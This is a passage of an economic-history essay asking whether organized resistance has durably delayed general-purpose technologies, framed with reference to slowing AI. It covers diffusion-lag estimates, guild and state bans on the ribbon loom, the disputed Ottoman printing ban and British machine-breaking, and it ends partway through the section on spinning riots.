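# Has organized resistance ever durably slowed a general-purpose technology? The historical record and what it implies for slowing AI

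## What counts as slowing a general-purpose technology

A general-purpose technology is used across most of an economy, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions in the industries that adopt it. Steam power, electricity and computing are the usual examples. Organized resistance is a deliberate attempt to stop or delay such a technology, or particular uses of it. Guilds, workers, rival firms, governments and campaigners have tried to do this through bans, sabotage, strikes, lobbying and legislation. Friction is anything that slows a technology without anyone intending it, such as disease, money sunk in older equipment, missing skills, or the decades manufacturers took to rearrange their factories around electric motors.

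Historians disagree about how much resistance achieved. Adrian Randall, who wrote on the English woollen workers, complained that mainstream economic history treated it as a minor irritation on the way to an inevitable outcome. The economic historian Joel Mokyr (1992), in *Technological Inertia in Economic History*, gave it a much larger role, suggesting that it helped end Britain's technological lead after 1850, though he conceded that its effects are hard to measure. Proposals to slow or cap artificial intelligence have made this old dispute current. AI is probably a general-purpose technology, as Kishtainy (2025) argues in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, because it has uses in many fields and changes how people come up with ideas.

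### The technology and its applications

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg brought the term "general-purpose technology" into growth theory in a 1995 paper. Most formal models until then had treated technology as a single number that multiplies output. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg instead described a small class of technologies that are used across many sectors, keep improving for a long time, and encourage invention elsewhere. For example, a better engine makes it more worthwhile to invent engine-driven machines, which in turn make it more worthwhile to improve the engine.

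Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar listed 24 general-purpose technologies in their book *Economic Transformations* (2005), from the domestication of plants to nanotechnology, including the printing press, the factory system and the railway. They later set out their full criteria in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*. By these criteria, a general-purpose technology develops together with a cluster of supporting technologies, makes many further inventions possible, changes social and political life as well as production, has no close substitute, has a wide range of applications, and starts out crude. The felt-tipped pen doesn't qualify because it has many close substitutes. The railway only provides transport, but it qualifies because nearly every industry needs transport.

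Which technologies belong on the list is debatable. Mokyr (2006), reviewing *Economic Transformations*, asked why the list includes ships but not the screw, which almost every mechanical device contains. Bekar and his co-authors accept that the difference is one of degree. For the history of resistance, these borderline cases matter less than the distinction between a general-purpose technology and its applications. The power loom was an application of steam (and of water power before that). Most people who resisted were attacking an application like this, a single machine in one trade that threatened their own work. A group could win such a fight outright without stopping the development of the steam engine, because the owners of mines, mills and ships kept paying engineers to improve it.

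A general-purpose technology also has no exact start date. Bekar and colleagues write that the electronic computer was clearly not one in 1950 and clearly was one in 1990, but that nobody can name the year it became one. Economic gains do not provide a date either. Steam raised British productivity noticeably only after 1830, according to work by the economic historian Nicholas Crafts that Kishtainy cites, because steam-powered industries were at first a small part of the economy. Lasers spread from observatories to shop tills without a noticeable jump in growth. Delay therefore has to mean reaching some stated level of use late.

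### How slowly technologies spread anyway

New technologies spread slowly even where nobody resists them. The usual benchmark is *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010), which covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. The average diffusion lag, the time between a technology's invention and its adoption in a country, was 45 years.

Few countries recorded when their first steamship or telephone arrived, so Comin and Hobijn inferred the dates from the shape of later growth. In their model, the use of a newly arrived technology grows quickly at first, because each new version adds a lot to the few already in use, and growth then settles towards a steady trend. After adjusting for national income, they could treat a curve that was still bending sharply as a sign of recent adoption. In the 2008 draft of the same paper, they estimated that merchant steamships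 and motor ships were adopted in 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria, which is 25, 80, 113 and 171 years after an American steamboat patent of 1788.

Adoption lags therefore varied widely around the average. In the draft, the average was 47 years, the median 35 and the standard deviation 39. Differences between technologies accounted for 54% of the variation and differences between countries for only 18%. Lags also shortened over time, and a technology invented ten years later had a lag 4.3 years shorter. Comin and Hobijn dropped 394 of the 1,278 cases, nearly a third, because their method dated adoption to more than ten years before the invention. The dropped cases included African countries that had been through decolonization or civil war, so the averages leave out some of the most disrupted histories.

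Three economists at the World Intellectual Property Organization have since extended the exercise to 31 technologies in 139 countries. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, put the average lag at 41 years. Some of their estimates:

| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag (years) | Range, leaving out the fastest and slowest tenth of countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rail freight | 1825 | 75 | 17 to 122 |
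| Telephone | 1876 | 51 | 1 to 92 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 | 19 to 71 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 | 12 to 66 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 | 39 to 65 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 11 to 17 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 1 to 9 |

Solar power does not fit a simple story of accelerating adoption. Its lag is measured from 1954, when Bell Labs made its silicon solar cell, but solar electricity did not become cheap until decades later. High prices can explain such a long lag without any opposition.

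None of these figures separates resistance from other obstacles to adoption. Comin and Hobijn's model has a single term for all barriers, which would reflect both a ban and a shortage of engineers. A country could therefore have a 60-year lag whether or not workers there broke machines.

### Four things that can be late

Resistance can delay a technology's invention, its first use in a country, its widespread use there, or improvements to the most advanced version anywhere in the world.

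Delayed inventions are the hardest to see. Mokyr argues that strong resistance not only stops new ideas but also discourages people from producing them. Wide use can come long after first use. A country may have had telephones for decades and still have very few, and Fink and colleagues find that developing economies use the technologies they have adopted about 53% as intensively as advanced economies do.

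Delay can be local, when one place or industry is late to first use a technology or to use it widely, or at the frontier, when the most advanced version anywhere arrives late. Diffusion lags can't be used to detect frontier delay. Comin and Hobijn assume that new methods appear in the world at a steady rate whatever any one country does, and measure how far behind each country runs. So a diffusion lag could stay at 45 years even if the frontier slipped by a decade.

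Resistance can delay a technology in one country without delaying it at the frontier, as happened with quinine. Protestant England associated the drug with the Jesuits, and Mokyr (1997), in *The Political Economy of Technological Change*, estimates that this delayed its full acceptance in Britain by half a century. It did not stop Catholic Europe from using the drug. To delay the frontier, opponents have to prevail in every place, or the only place, that can advance it.

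Countries that adopt a technology late also catch up. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that countries' levels of use converged by about 4% a year for a typical technology, and three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones. If a group keeps a machine out of its region for ten years, the region may still use it about as much as its neighbours do thirty years on.

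### Measuring a delay

Delay is the time between the date a place would have reached some level of adoption without the resistance and the date it actually did. The first date is a counterfactual that nobody can observe, and nearly all the disagreement is about how to estimate it.

The level has to stay fixed because resistance can bend the course of adoption in different ways. Since Zvi Griliches studied hybrid corn in the 1950s, economists have often described the share of adopters with an S-shaped curve,

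$$Y(t)=\frac{c}{1+e^{-(a+bt)}}$$

where *c* is the final share, *b* the speed of adoption and *a* a constant that places the curve in time. Solving for the date at which adoption reaches a level *L* gives

$$t(L)=\frac{1}{b}\left[\ln\frac{L}{c-L}-a\right]$$

A ban that only postpones the start lowers *a*, so the delay is the same at 5% adoption as at 50%. Harassment that deters some adopters every year lowers *b*, so the delay grows as *L* rises. A permanent restriction lowers *c*. If *c* falls below *L*, adoption never reaches *L*, and the delay can't be measured in years. The curve is only a rough guide, because Comin and colleagues found that it stops fitting when the measure includes how heavily each adopter uses the technology.

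Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new machine reaches half the workshops in region A in 1850 and half those in region B in 1865, and that workers rioted against it only in B. The riots explain only part of the 15-year gap, because wages are also lower in B. A labour-saving machine therefore saves less money there, and a study of the two regions finds that wages explain 6 of the 15 years. The counterfactual date, when B would have reached the halfway mark without the riots, is then 1856, and the delay is 9 years. That estimate is still provisional. If coal was also expensive in B, that explains part of the remaining delay. If the riots drove machine-makers out of B and into A, then A adopted the machine sooner than it otherwise would have, and its date is a poor guide to when B would have adopted it without the riots.

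Comparing regions, as in that example, is the most common way to build a counterfactual. The comparison can mislead because places with strong resistance differ from other places to begin with. Mokyr notes that resisters did best in old industries, in concentrated districts where people knew each other well and had institutions to protect them. An old industrial district may be slow to change for reasons other than resistance.

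Economists try to get round this with an instrumental variable, which is something that changed the amount of resistance but could not have affected adoption in any other way. If it made some districts riot more, more or less by accident, the difference in their later adoption is the effect of the riots. The second condition is hard to meet. Earlier food riots, for example, seem to meet the first, because experience of collective action over other matters made it easier to organize against machinery, and Randall linked food riots in the west of England with machine-breaking there. But food riots also tend to happen where people are poor, and low wages discourage mechanization directly, so the estimate would wrongly attribute the effect of cheap labour to resistance. If an instrument has only a weak influence on resistance, small flaws in it also produce large errors in the result.

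A before-and-after comparison follows one place across the date of a ban or its repeal. This avoids the differences between regions but can't separate the effect of the ban or repeal from everything else that changed at the time. Bans often come in slumps, when firms would have bought few machines anyway. Legislators often repeal a ban once it has stopped mattering, so adoption that was already under way looks like the result of the repeal. Comparing an old, contested technology with a newer, uncontested one is even less reliable, because the lag between invention and adoption has shortened so much with each decade.

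All three methods also depend on which cases historians have studied. Riots, trials and acts of parliament leave records, so the familiar cases involve dramatic fights. Most changes of technique provoke no fight. Mokyr mentions the switch from dot-matrix to ink-jet printers, which nobody protested. A collection of famous cases will therefore exaggerate how often resistance occurs. It may also understate how often resistance succeeds, because an inventor who gave up early left no record. There is no reason to think that these opposite errors cancel out.

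To compare cases, this section counts a delay as durable if resistance caused it and it lasted at least 20 years. The threshold is a convention with no special standing among economists. Twenty years is a little under half the average diffusion lag and covers much of a working life. It is a low bar for railways, whose normal lag was 75 years, but a very high one for the internet, where it is more than three times the normal lag. The 9-year delay from the invented riots above would be far too short to count.

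### Why losers turn to politics

A person who dislikes a new technique can decline to buy it, but the market gives them no other way to oppose it. A hand weaver who refuses to use a power loom does not stop a nearby mill from using one. Mokyr (1996) builds his account of resistance in *Innovation and Its Enemies* on the point that it is hard to vote "no" in a market.

Societies have seldom left the choice of technology to the market alone. Mokyr writes the actual decision rule as a mixture:

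$$G=\alpha G_M+\beta G_D+(1-\alpha-\beta)G_V$$

*G* is the decision to adopt or reject a technology. Under the market rule, *G*<sub>M</sub>, firms adopt whatever is profitable, so each person's wishes count in proportion to their spending. Under *G*<sub>D</sub>, an authorized or self-appointed group decides. Mokyr's examples include a parliament, a panel of experts, a court, a dictator and a violent mob. Under *G*<sub>V</sub>, everyone has one vote. The weights α and β can be read as the shares of cases decided by the market and by such groups. There is room for politics unless α equals 1.

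Suppose a machine raises total income but lowers the income of the people it displaces. The winners could in principle compensate them and still come out ahead. They rarely do so directly, because it is hard to identify the losers, measure what they lost, and get many scattered winners to pay. Uncompensated losers then have a reason to shrink α, for example by demanding that new machines require a licence, and afterwards to lobby whoever grants the licences. In Mokyr's terms, every case of resistance is a struggle over the decision rule or within it. The losers can prevail even when outnumbered, because the gains from a new technique usually go to consumers, a little to each, while the losses fall heavily on a few people who know one another and can organize.

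Mokyr finds few cases in which owners of old equipment fought new technology, though they might seem to have as much to lose as workers. He explains this by what each side can sell. Mill owners in Lancashire held valuable sites on rivers, and when steam engines made those sites less valuable, they took the loss and bought steam engines. A skilled artisan could not switch this way, because he could not sell the skill he had spent many years acquiring, and at forty he was unlikely to learn another as well. Factory owners often preferred to hire the young in any case, and the chance that his children might do well out of the factory was little comfort to him.

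Mokyr gives exceptions to this explanation. Owners do resist a new technology when a patent shuts them out or when only some of them can get credit to buy it. In eighteenth-century Norway, fishermen opposed fishing with multiple lines, a more productive method that only the better-off could afford to equip. Some opponents have no income at stake but judge a technology too dangerous or prefer a different one. Ruling elites have also blocked technologies because they feared losing power rather than income.

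Mokyr's account is better at predicting who will resist than how long their resistance will last. To explain how long it lasts, he looks to the attitude of the authorities and to trade. A parliament or a guild can set the decision rule only within its own territory, so goods that foreigners make more cheaply by the forbidden method still arrive at the border. He argues that Britain's loyalty to free trade in the later nineteenth century seriously limited what British opponents of new techniques could stop.

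## Guild and state bans on the ribbon loom and the printing press, 1450–1800

Town councils and governments in several countries banned the ribbon loom, and enough of their dated decrees survive to estimate how long they held it back. Between 1685 and the 1760s, German ribbon makers who obeyed the Holy Roman Emperor's ban had to compete with cheaper Swiss and Dutch ribbons woven on the loom. Unlike the loom, which served only one trade, the printing press was a general-purpose technology. Ottoman sultans may never have banned it, although many histories describe a ban lasting more than two centuries.

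### How a guild got a machine banned

A craft guild was an association of the master craftsmen of one trade in one place, usually a town. Its charter gave the masters the exclusive right to make and sell certain goods there and to employ workers in the trade. *The Economics of Guilds* (Ogilvie 2014) describes how masters got rulers to enforce these rights in return for gifts, loans and help in collecting taxes. Masters were a small minority, at most 5% of the inhabitants in Paris or Florence, and the 21 guilds of the German town of Fulda averaged 13 members each in 1784. Customers and would-be competitors lost more in total but were too scattered to organize.

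To keep out a machine, a guild could start by forbidding its members to use it. Because nobody else could lawfully practise the trade in that town, the rule worked almost like a public ban, and the courts punished offenders. In 1669 a town court fined a weaver named Hannss Schrotter a maidservant's annual wage for employing a female servant to weave, which his guild's rules prohibited. The guild could also petition the council or the prince to outlaw the machine by name and to stop imports of goods that foreigners made on it. Guilds also boycotted workers from places that used forbidden techniques, so a journeyman, a trained worker who was not yet a master, could damage his career by working on a forbidden loom.

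Many guild members believed that the amount of work was fixed. A fourteenth-century Catalan writer imagined a shoemaker whose new tools let him make 70 shoes a day while others made 20, and concluded that he would ruin one or two hundred other shoemakers.

### The ribbon loom and the decrees against it

A weaver at an ordinary loom made one ribbon at a time. The new loom, known in German as the *Bandmühle* (ribbon mill) and in English as the engine loom or Dutch loom, wove several side by side. The weaver stood in front of it and drove the whole mechanism with a lever. Early versions wove four to six ribbons at once, and those in Basel wove up to sixteen.

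An Italian abbot named Lancellotti wrote that a man from Danzig (now Gdańsk) had seen a ribbon loom there about fifty years earlier, and that the mayor, afraid it would put many people out of work, had the inventor secretly strangled or drowned. If this happened, it may have delayed the loom everywhere, since the Dutch took it up only in the early seventeenth century, 70 years or more later. But Lancellotti was repeating someone else's memory, and his book appeared in Venice in 1636, supposedly 57 years after he wrote it.

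The later bans are better documented. In Leiden, weavers rioted after the loom came into use around 1629, and the town council prohibited it. The States General, the assembly of the Dutch provinces, restricted it in several decrees from 1632 onwards, then permitted it under conditions in December 1661. Cologne banned it in 1676, around the time its arrival in England was causing disturbances among workers. In February 1685 Emperor Leopold I forbade it throughout the Holy Roman Empire. Hamburg's senate had the loom burnt in public. Charles VI renewed the imperial ban in February 1719, and Saxony did not openly allow the loom until 1765.

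Guilds were not behind all of these bans. Weavers without a guild charter could also get a ban by rioting. Leiden's council banned the ribbon loom, even though the city is one of Ogilvie's main examples of a place that limited or abolished its textile guilds and prospered from new fabrics and methods.

### Basel's rise as a ribbon centre

Dutch authorities also forbade anyone to export the loom. According to Burghartz's history of early capitalism in Basel, *Aufbruch in den Kapitalismus*, Emanuel Hoffmann smuggled one home from Haarlem in 1667 after a long stay with relatives in Amsterdam. In the Basel Historical Museum's version, Hoffmann was a Haarlem weaver who designed the loom, and Basel's weavers reconstructed it around 1670.

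By 1670 Basel had 22 ribbon looms, and that year the guild ribbon weavers complained to the city council. They feared the competition and worried that the Empire would shut out all Basel ribbons as inferior goods. Mokyr's account would predict this appeal to politics by the losers, but the merchants who owned the looms also lobbied the council. They offered to pay a new export tax on their output, which helped win the council over. It kept the loom out of the city but allowed it in the surrounding villages, where merchants supplied silk and looms to families who wove at home.

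The number of looms grew by about 12% a year to 222 in 1690, then by about 2.4% a year to 2,206 in 1786. In the 1680s, the decade of the first imperial ban, Basel's merchants became the leading suppliers of silk ribbon to the Empire.

Basel still took the ban seriously. When the braid-makers of Augsburg got it renewed in 1719, Basel's merchants' council warned that several thousand people in the city and its villages would starve. Envoys achieved little at the imperial court in Vienna, but Basel then reached a fairly cheap settlement in Frankfurt that kept Frankfurt's trade fair open to Basel's merchants. The bans may also be part of why Basel's trade barely grew in the years before 1720.

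The bans were enforced, but unevenly. Ogilvie, drawing partly on the historian Ulrich Pfister, writes that most European governments blocked imports of ribbons made on the loom. Merchants who could sell at the Frankfurt fair had a way around such a block. In *Craft guilds and technological change*, a chapter of *Guilds, Innovation, and the European Economy, 1400–1800*, Pfister (2008) compares the guild-controlled ribbon trades of Cologne, Augsburg and London with those of Basel and Krefeld, which grew outside guild control. He also traces the decline of Augsburg's guild ribbon weavers, which the ban did not prevent.

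### How long the bans delayed the loom

The time between a ban and open use gives an upper limit for the delay in each place:

| Place | Ban | Open use | Longest delay the ban could explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch Republic | 1629 (Leiden) | 1661, under conditions | 32 years |
| Prussia | 1685 (imperial) | 1749 | 64 years |
| Vienna | 1685 (imperial) | 1762 | 77 years |
| Saxony | 1685 (imperial) | 1765 | 80 years |
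| Basel | None in the villages | 1667–1670 | None |

These figures assume that ribbon makers would have adopted the loom at once if nobody had stopped them. Cologne banned the loom in 1676, but it is missing here because its figure can't be calculated without a date for when the loom was used openly there.

The Prussian case offers the best evidence that the ban made a difference. When Frederick II permitted the loom in July 1749, he explained that his ribbon makers still used slow, labor-intensive looms and could not match Swiss and Dutch prices. He saw no reason to give up a useful machine just because the laws of other states treated it as contrary to guild custom. To break the boycott, he guaranteed that journeymen and apprentices who worked on the new loom would keep their standing in the guild, and he threatened to penalize anyone who held the work against them.

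The true delays were probably shorter than the table's figures. Some weavers used the loom secretly, as Frederick noted of the Dutch. The expense of the looms and the need to find buyers also slowed newcomers. In 1731 a Prussian official recruited Hans Peter Thommen, a ribbon trader from the Basel countryside, who moved to Potsdam with a group of skilled weavers but had little success, even with official support. In 1762 Maria Theresa, the daughter of the emperor who had renewed the ban, licensed Marx von Känel, also from the Basel countryside, to open a ribbon factory near Vienna. It almost went bankrupt in 1769, partly because Basel ribbons were still cheaper.

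But Basel's lead was partly a result of the bans, which had kept German competitors on slower looms for decades. So some of the apparent friction in Potsdam and Vienna was a late effect of resistance.

The bans probably caused a durable local delay, meaning one of at least 20 years, in both Prussia and Saxony. For the delay to fall below that threshold, friction would have to explain more than 44 of the 64 years in Prussia and more than 60 of the 80 in Saxony, which is possible but unlikely given how fast the loom spread around Basel. The Dutch case is more doubtful because the authorities there restricted the loom for much of the period without stopping its use entirely.

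Unless the Danzig story is true, there is no sign that resistance delayed the loom's technical development. The most productive looms were in Basel, and the bans could reduce Basel's sales but not stop production there. There was also little progress to delay, since the loom's basic mechanism stayed the same even after owners fitted electric motors.

### The dispute over guilds and innovation

Guilds opposed the ribbon loom, but historians disagree about their effect on innovation as a whole. Epstein (1998), in *Craft Guilds, Apprenticeship, and Technological Change in Preindustrial Europe*, argued that guilds existed mainly to make apprenticeship work. A master spent time and materials on a beginner and recovered the cost only later, once the apprentice could do useful work for little pay. If apprentices could leave as soon as they had learned something, masters would not bother to teach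 them. By enforcing the contracts, guilds maintained a supply of people who could copy and improve techniques. Journeymen then carried what they knew from town to town.

Epstein also doubted that guilds could stop much. Town councils, merchants and rival crafts worked against them, and many craftsmen avoided joining. In Vienna in 1736, only 32% of more than 10,000 master artisans belonged to a guild. He pointed out that guilds lasted for over 500 years and disappeared because states abolished them by decree, which would be hard to explain if they had been hopelessly backward.

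The figures on apprenticeship are mixed evidence for this view. Epstein and Prak, in their *Introduction* to the volume containing Pfister's chapter, report that of almost 2,000 carpenters' apprentices in London between 1540 and 1589, 40% became full members of the trade, 15% died and 45% left. Masters clearly had reason to worry about losing apprentices, but nearly half of these left despite guild rules, so enforcement may have mattered less than Epstein thought. He and Prak suggest that many left once they had learned as much as they needed.

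In *Can We Rehabilitate the Guilds?*, Ogilvie argued that defenders of guilds contradict themselves by claiming that guilds were too weak to enforce harmful rules but strong enough to enforce useful ones. She also argued that apprenticeship did not need guilds, since many successful industries trained people through private contracts, and outsiders whom the guilds had refused to train learned the same skills anyway. Some defenders had suggested that the ribbon loom's benefits were mostly exaggerated. Ogilvie replied that guild masters would not have spent money to fight a technique that didn't work. The two thousand looms around Basel support her argument.

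Her own research was on makers of worsted, a smooth woollen cloth, in the German state of Württemberg. Between 1619 and 1621 an Italian merchant tried to introduce French and Dutch techniques there at the prince's invitation. The local guilds of merchants, dyers and weavers opposed him so fiercely that he left and refused every invitation to return. English and Dutch producers adopted innovations that the Württemberg guilds resisted, but their competition did not force the guilds to change. Trade barriers, transport costs and political pressure on buyers protected the guilds' markets for generations.

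Ogilvie also compares regions. In Normandy in 1782, 85% of cotton manufacturing took place in small guild-free areas. English textile machinery reached the Rhineland and Saxony before the rest of German-speaking Europe. In the Rhineland, entrepreneurs could bypass the guilds with a permit from a neighbouring state, and in Saxony rulers had been weakening the guilds since the sixteenth century. These comparisons are suggestive, but industries may have settled in guild-free places for other reasons, such as cheaper labour. Saxony also fits the pattern badly for ribbons, because it allowed the ribbon loom so late.

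Epstein and Ogilvie disagree less about machines like the ribbon loom than about guilds in general. Epstein and Prak accept that craftsmen preferred labour-intensive innovations to capital-intensive ones, which they often strongly disliked. The ribbon loom was a costly machine that replaced labour. Guilds could therefore have helped skills to spread, as Epstein argues, and still have blocked the ribbon loom, as Ogilvie argues.

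Ogilvie's reply to the point about weak enforcement also helps explain how a ban that some people evade still delays adoption. Weavers who broke the rules risked fines and confiscation, so those with the least to gain from a new technique would not have adopted it.

### Printing in the Ottoman Empire

Gutenberg was printing in Mainz by the 1450s, and printing was commonplace in Europe from the early sixteenth century. It became widespread in the Middle East only in the nineteenth. The traditional explanation is that Sultan Bayezid II banned printing in 1485, that Selim I renewed the ban in 1515, and that it lasted until Ahmed III approved a Turkish press in 1727. That would be a 242-year delay of a general-purpose technology, about three times the longest possible delay of the ribbon loom.

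The Ottoman Empire had presses during that time. Two Jewish brothers, David and Samuel Nahmias, set one up in Constantinople in the late fifteenth century, as Khabar Keslan's *Pluralism's Imprint* recounts. This was within 15 years of the supposed ban. Religious minorities went on printing for centuries, but the empire lacked printing for Muslim readers in Turkish, which Ottomans wrote in Arabic characters.

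The scholar İbrahim Müteferrika and several court officials founded the press that Ahmed III approved, and Müteferrika printed books there from 1729 to 1742. In his decree, the sultan listed as many as ten benefits of printing and predicted that books would become numerous. But he allowed the press to print only secular works, leaving the Quran and other religious texts to the copyists, who feared for their profession.

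Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin (2010), in *The Political Economy of Mass Printing*, ask why the Ottomans waited almost three centuries to permit printing in their own language when they were quick to adopt new military technology. They argue that sultans relied on religious authorities for legitimacy, which made their subjects cheaper to tax. The religious authorities' influence depended on their control over how knowledge was passed on. Unlike cannon, cheap books would have weakened that influence, so a sultan who allowed printing could lose more revenue than he gained.

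Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin (2012) contrast the Ottoman Empire with Europe, where the bond between rulers and the Church had weakened more than a century before Gutenberg. European rulers had little reason to stop the press, and the Church could not have stopped it alone. Ottoman rulers dropped their opposition to the press in the eighteenth century, after they had found other sources of legitimacy.

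This theory explains why sultans might have wanted to restrict the press, but it isn't evidence that they banned it. The exclusion of religious books in 1727 fits the theory well, but it also fits the simpler explanation that copyists lobbied to protect their income, as a guild would have done.

Schwartz (2017), in *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?*, concluded that the surviving sources do not support the claim that Ottoman sultans banned printing. She traced the claim to early modern European writers who wanted to explain why Ottomans did not print, which they took as a sign of Ottoman inadequacy. Ottoman authors adopted the story in the nineteenth century, and twentieth-century historians turned it into an accepted fact.

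*Printing banned by Islam?* (Pearse, 2009) quotes a European report, often cited in this debate, that describes Ottoman unwillingness to print but mentions no ban. The report's author wrote that the Ottomans could not be persuaded to print because they thought their scriptures would no longer be scriptures if printed. He added that they rejected public clocks for fear of weakening the muezzins, who call Muslims to prayer. Pearse also relays the historian John-Paul Ghobrial's suggestion that another early reference concerned only non-Muslims who wanted to print in the language of the ruling Muslims. Later retellings could have turned such a narrow rule into a general ban.

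Another explanation is that few Muslim readers wanted printed books. Ayalon's *The Arabic Print Revolution* treats Müteferrika's press as something of an accident in a society that was not ready for it, and dates the real start of printing in Turkish and Arabic to the following century. In Cairo, the first Ottoman city with a lasting print culture, the government printed from the 1820s and private firms printed for profit from the 1850s, according to Schwartz's *Meaningful Mediums*. If a ban had been the main obstacle, printing should have spread soon after 1727, but it took another century or more.

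Müteferrika's difficulties don't show that demand for print was low in general, because the sultan's decree kept him out of the market for religious books, which were probably among the texts that most people wanted. Broadstreet's *Ottoman Governance and Development* maps a much lower density of presses in the Ottoman Empire by 1700, but a ban, tight regulation or a lack of buyers could each have caused this.

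About 400 years passed between Gutenberg's first books and the private presses of Cairo. Some 35 of them came before the alleged ban, 242 during it, and about 125 after Ahmed III's approval. In the traditional story, a ban explains only the 242 years, and Schwartz's criticism leaves no good reason to attribute even those to one. Official hostility or pressure from copyists may have caused some of the delay, possibly more than 20 years, but nobody has shown how much. The clearest documented restriction, the limit on religious books, dates from the year the ban supposedly ended.

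### Why bans stopped at the border

No Ottoman decision could have delayed advances in printing, because the people improving it worked in Europe. Ribbon looms spread despite bans because village joiners and locksmiths around Basel could build and repair them, and weavers who moved took their knowledge of the looms with them. Ribbons were also light and valuable, so they were easy to sell far from where they were made.

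Basel's council tried to keep the ribbon loom to itself and failed. In 1722 it forbade the export of ribbon looms from the countryside, and in 1737 it forbade workers to take jobs abroad, under threat of losing their property. Thommen had already left for Potsdam. From the 1730s, other weavers from Basel and its villages helped to run ribbon looms in Marseille and Nîmes. The authorities jailed von Känel because he had worked for a ribbon firm in another Swiss town, but he escaped and set up his factory near Vienna. Whole families of weavers followed him without permission.

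A ban could even build up an industry across the border. France banned the printing of patterned cotton cloth until 1759. In 1746, four young businessmen opened a cotton-printing works in Mulhouse, then an independent city just outside French territory. By the end of the century, the industry employed 40,000 people in the surrounding region.

Competition from abroad did not always end a ban. It led Frederick II to permit the ribbon loom, but only 64 years after the imperial edict, and it did not change the worsted guilds of Württemberg at all. Governments could keep an outdated method in use for a long time if they were willing to protect it and make their own consumers pay for it.

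Tokugawa Japan is the usual example of a state isolated enough to give up a technology altogether. Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) describes how the Japanese took up firearms after 1543, made them in large numbers, and then almost abandoned them under shoguns who restricted gun-making from the early seventeenth century. Later historians have doubted much of this. Lords kept their arsenals, and villagers owned many guns, which they used to protect crops from animals. The long peace after the civil wars also reduced demand for new weapons, regardless of the restrictions. In Europe, where wars continued, gunsmiths kept improving firearms.

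## Machine-breaking in Britain and France, 1760–1850

In the second half of the eighteenth century, British inventors built machines that could spin, weave and thresh with much less labour. Unlike the German ribbon makers, who had got the ribbon loom banned, British workers had no guilds strong enough to win a ban on the new machines. They petitioned Parliament to enforce old laws that protected their trades, and when petitions failed, some of them destroyed the machines. Crowds in Normandy also destroyed machines in 1789. The attacks delayed some machines in some districts by up to about 14 years, but no delay clearly lasted 20 years, the threshold for counting it as durable.

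### Two kinds of machine-breaking

Hobsbawm (1952), in *The machine breakers*, argued that much machine-breaking had nothing to do with new technology, though historians had long treated machine-breakers as desperate people lashing out at progress. Workers often destroyed an employer's property to make him raise wages or keep to an agreement, which he called "collective bargaining by riot". Only some wanted to get rid of the machine itself, usually because it replaced their labour.

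Wrecking was a practical way to bargain before trade unions were strong. Textile workers were scattered across many villages, had no strike funds, and could not easily stop others from taking their places. But replacements could not work with broken equipment. Northumberland coal miners burned pithead machinery in the 1740s and won a large wage rise. Miners smashed machines again in 1765 and won the right to choose a new employer when their yearly contracts ended. They needed that machinery for their own jobs, so a count of broken machines overstates how much workers opposed technology.

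Workers who opposed machines were often selective. Lancashire crowds in 1778–80 destroyed large spinning jennies, which were suitable only for factories, but spared those with 24 spindles or fewer. Hobsbawm thought resistance to the machines themselves was surprisingly weak, partly because employers mostly installed them when trade was good and displaced workers could find other jobs. By the next slump, trained operators were running the machines and the hand workers had lost control of the trade.

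The timing of the attacks also makes it harder to measure how much they delayed adoption. Griffin, in *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, points out that the main waves of machine-breaking came in 1811, 1816, 1826 and 1830, all years of crisis or depression, when employers would have bought few machines anyway.

### The Midlands Luddites

The Luddites began in the Nottinghamshire stocking trade in 1811. They signed letters in the name of Ned Ludd, an apprentice who, according to the story, had flattened the workings of his stocking frame with a hammer. The stocking frame was a hand-operated knitting machine that had been in use for about two hundred years. Most knitters rented their frames from hosiers, the merchants who gave out the work and sold the stockings.

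Randall (2006), in *'Engines of Mischief'*, traces the dispute to falling piece rates, a glut of frames and knitters, and a cheap new kind of stocking. In early 1811 knitters in the village of Arnold broke into workshops and removed the jack-wires, small parts that the frames needed to work. They left the frames otherwise undamaged and, according to Griffin, kept the wires in local churches as security for the hosiers' good behaviour. On 11 March, after a demonstration in Nottingham, a crowd at Arnold broke 50 or 60 frames. The hosiers met on 26 March and recommended a return to the old prices. Attacks died away during April and resumed in the autumn when the agreement broke down, a pattern consistent with bargaining over pay.

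The wide frame is a partial exception. Knitters had long used it without dispute to make pantaloons and other goods. Disputes began when hosiers used it to make flat cloth, which they cut and sewed into stockings called cut-ups. The work took less skill, so hosiers could give it to women and apprentices. Attackers who broke into a hosier's house at Bulwell in November 1811 destroyed the wide frames and left the standard ones alone. Knitters later broke some standard frames too, where employers paid reduced wages. They were objecting to one use of an existing machine, but the Duke of Newcastle described the wide frame to the government as a new machine that let women replace men, which would make these attacks resistance to labour-saving technology.

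The Midlands attacks probably did not measurably delay any new technology. The historian Jeff Horn, in Saylor Academy's *Machine-Breaking in England and France*, estimates that the Midlands Luddites destroyed about 1,000 of 25,000 frames in the first year. The knitters' best result was a temporary return to the old prices.

### Delays in spinning, weaving and cloth finishing

The spinning jenny let one person spin many threads at once. Crowds around Blackburn and Bolton burned the first jennies in 1768 and 1769, but resistance soon faded because the growing cotton industry gave displaced spinners other work. Larger machines met stronger resistance ten years later. A crowd attacked Richard Arkwright's cotton mill at Birkacre, and guards shot two men dead and a third drowned. The crowd later returned and destroyed the mill. Griffin writes that such riots delayed the machines in Lancashire,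 though for less time than in Somerset, where protests in 1776 and 1781 prevented wide use of the jenny until the late 1780s. Resistance could therefore have delayed the jenny in Somerset by at most about 12 years, and the actual delay was shorter because jennies would have taken some time to spread anyway.

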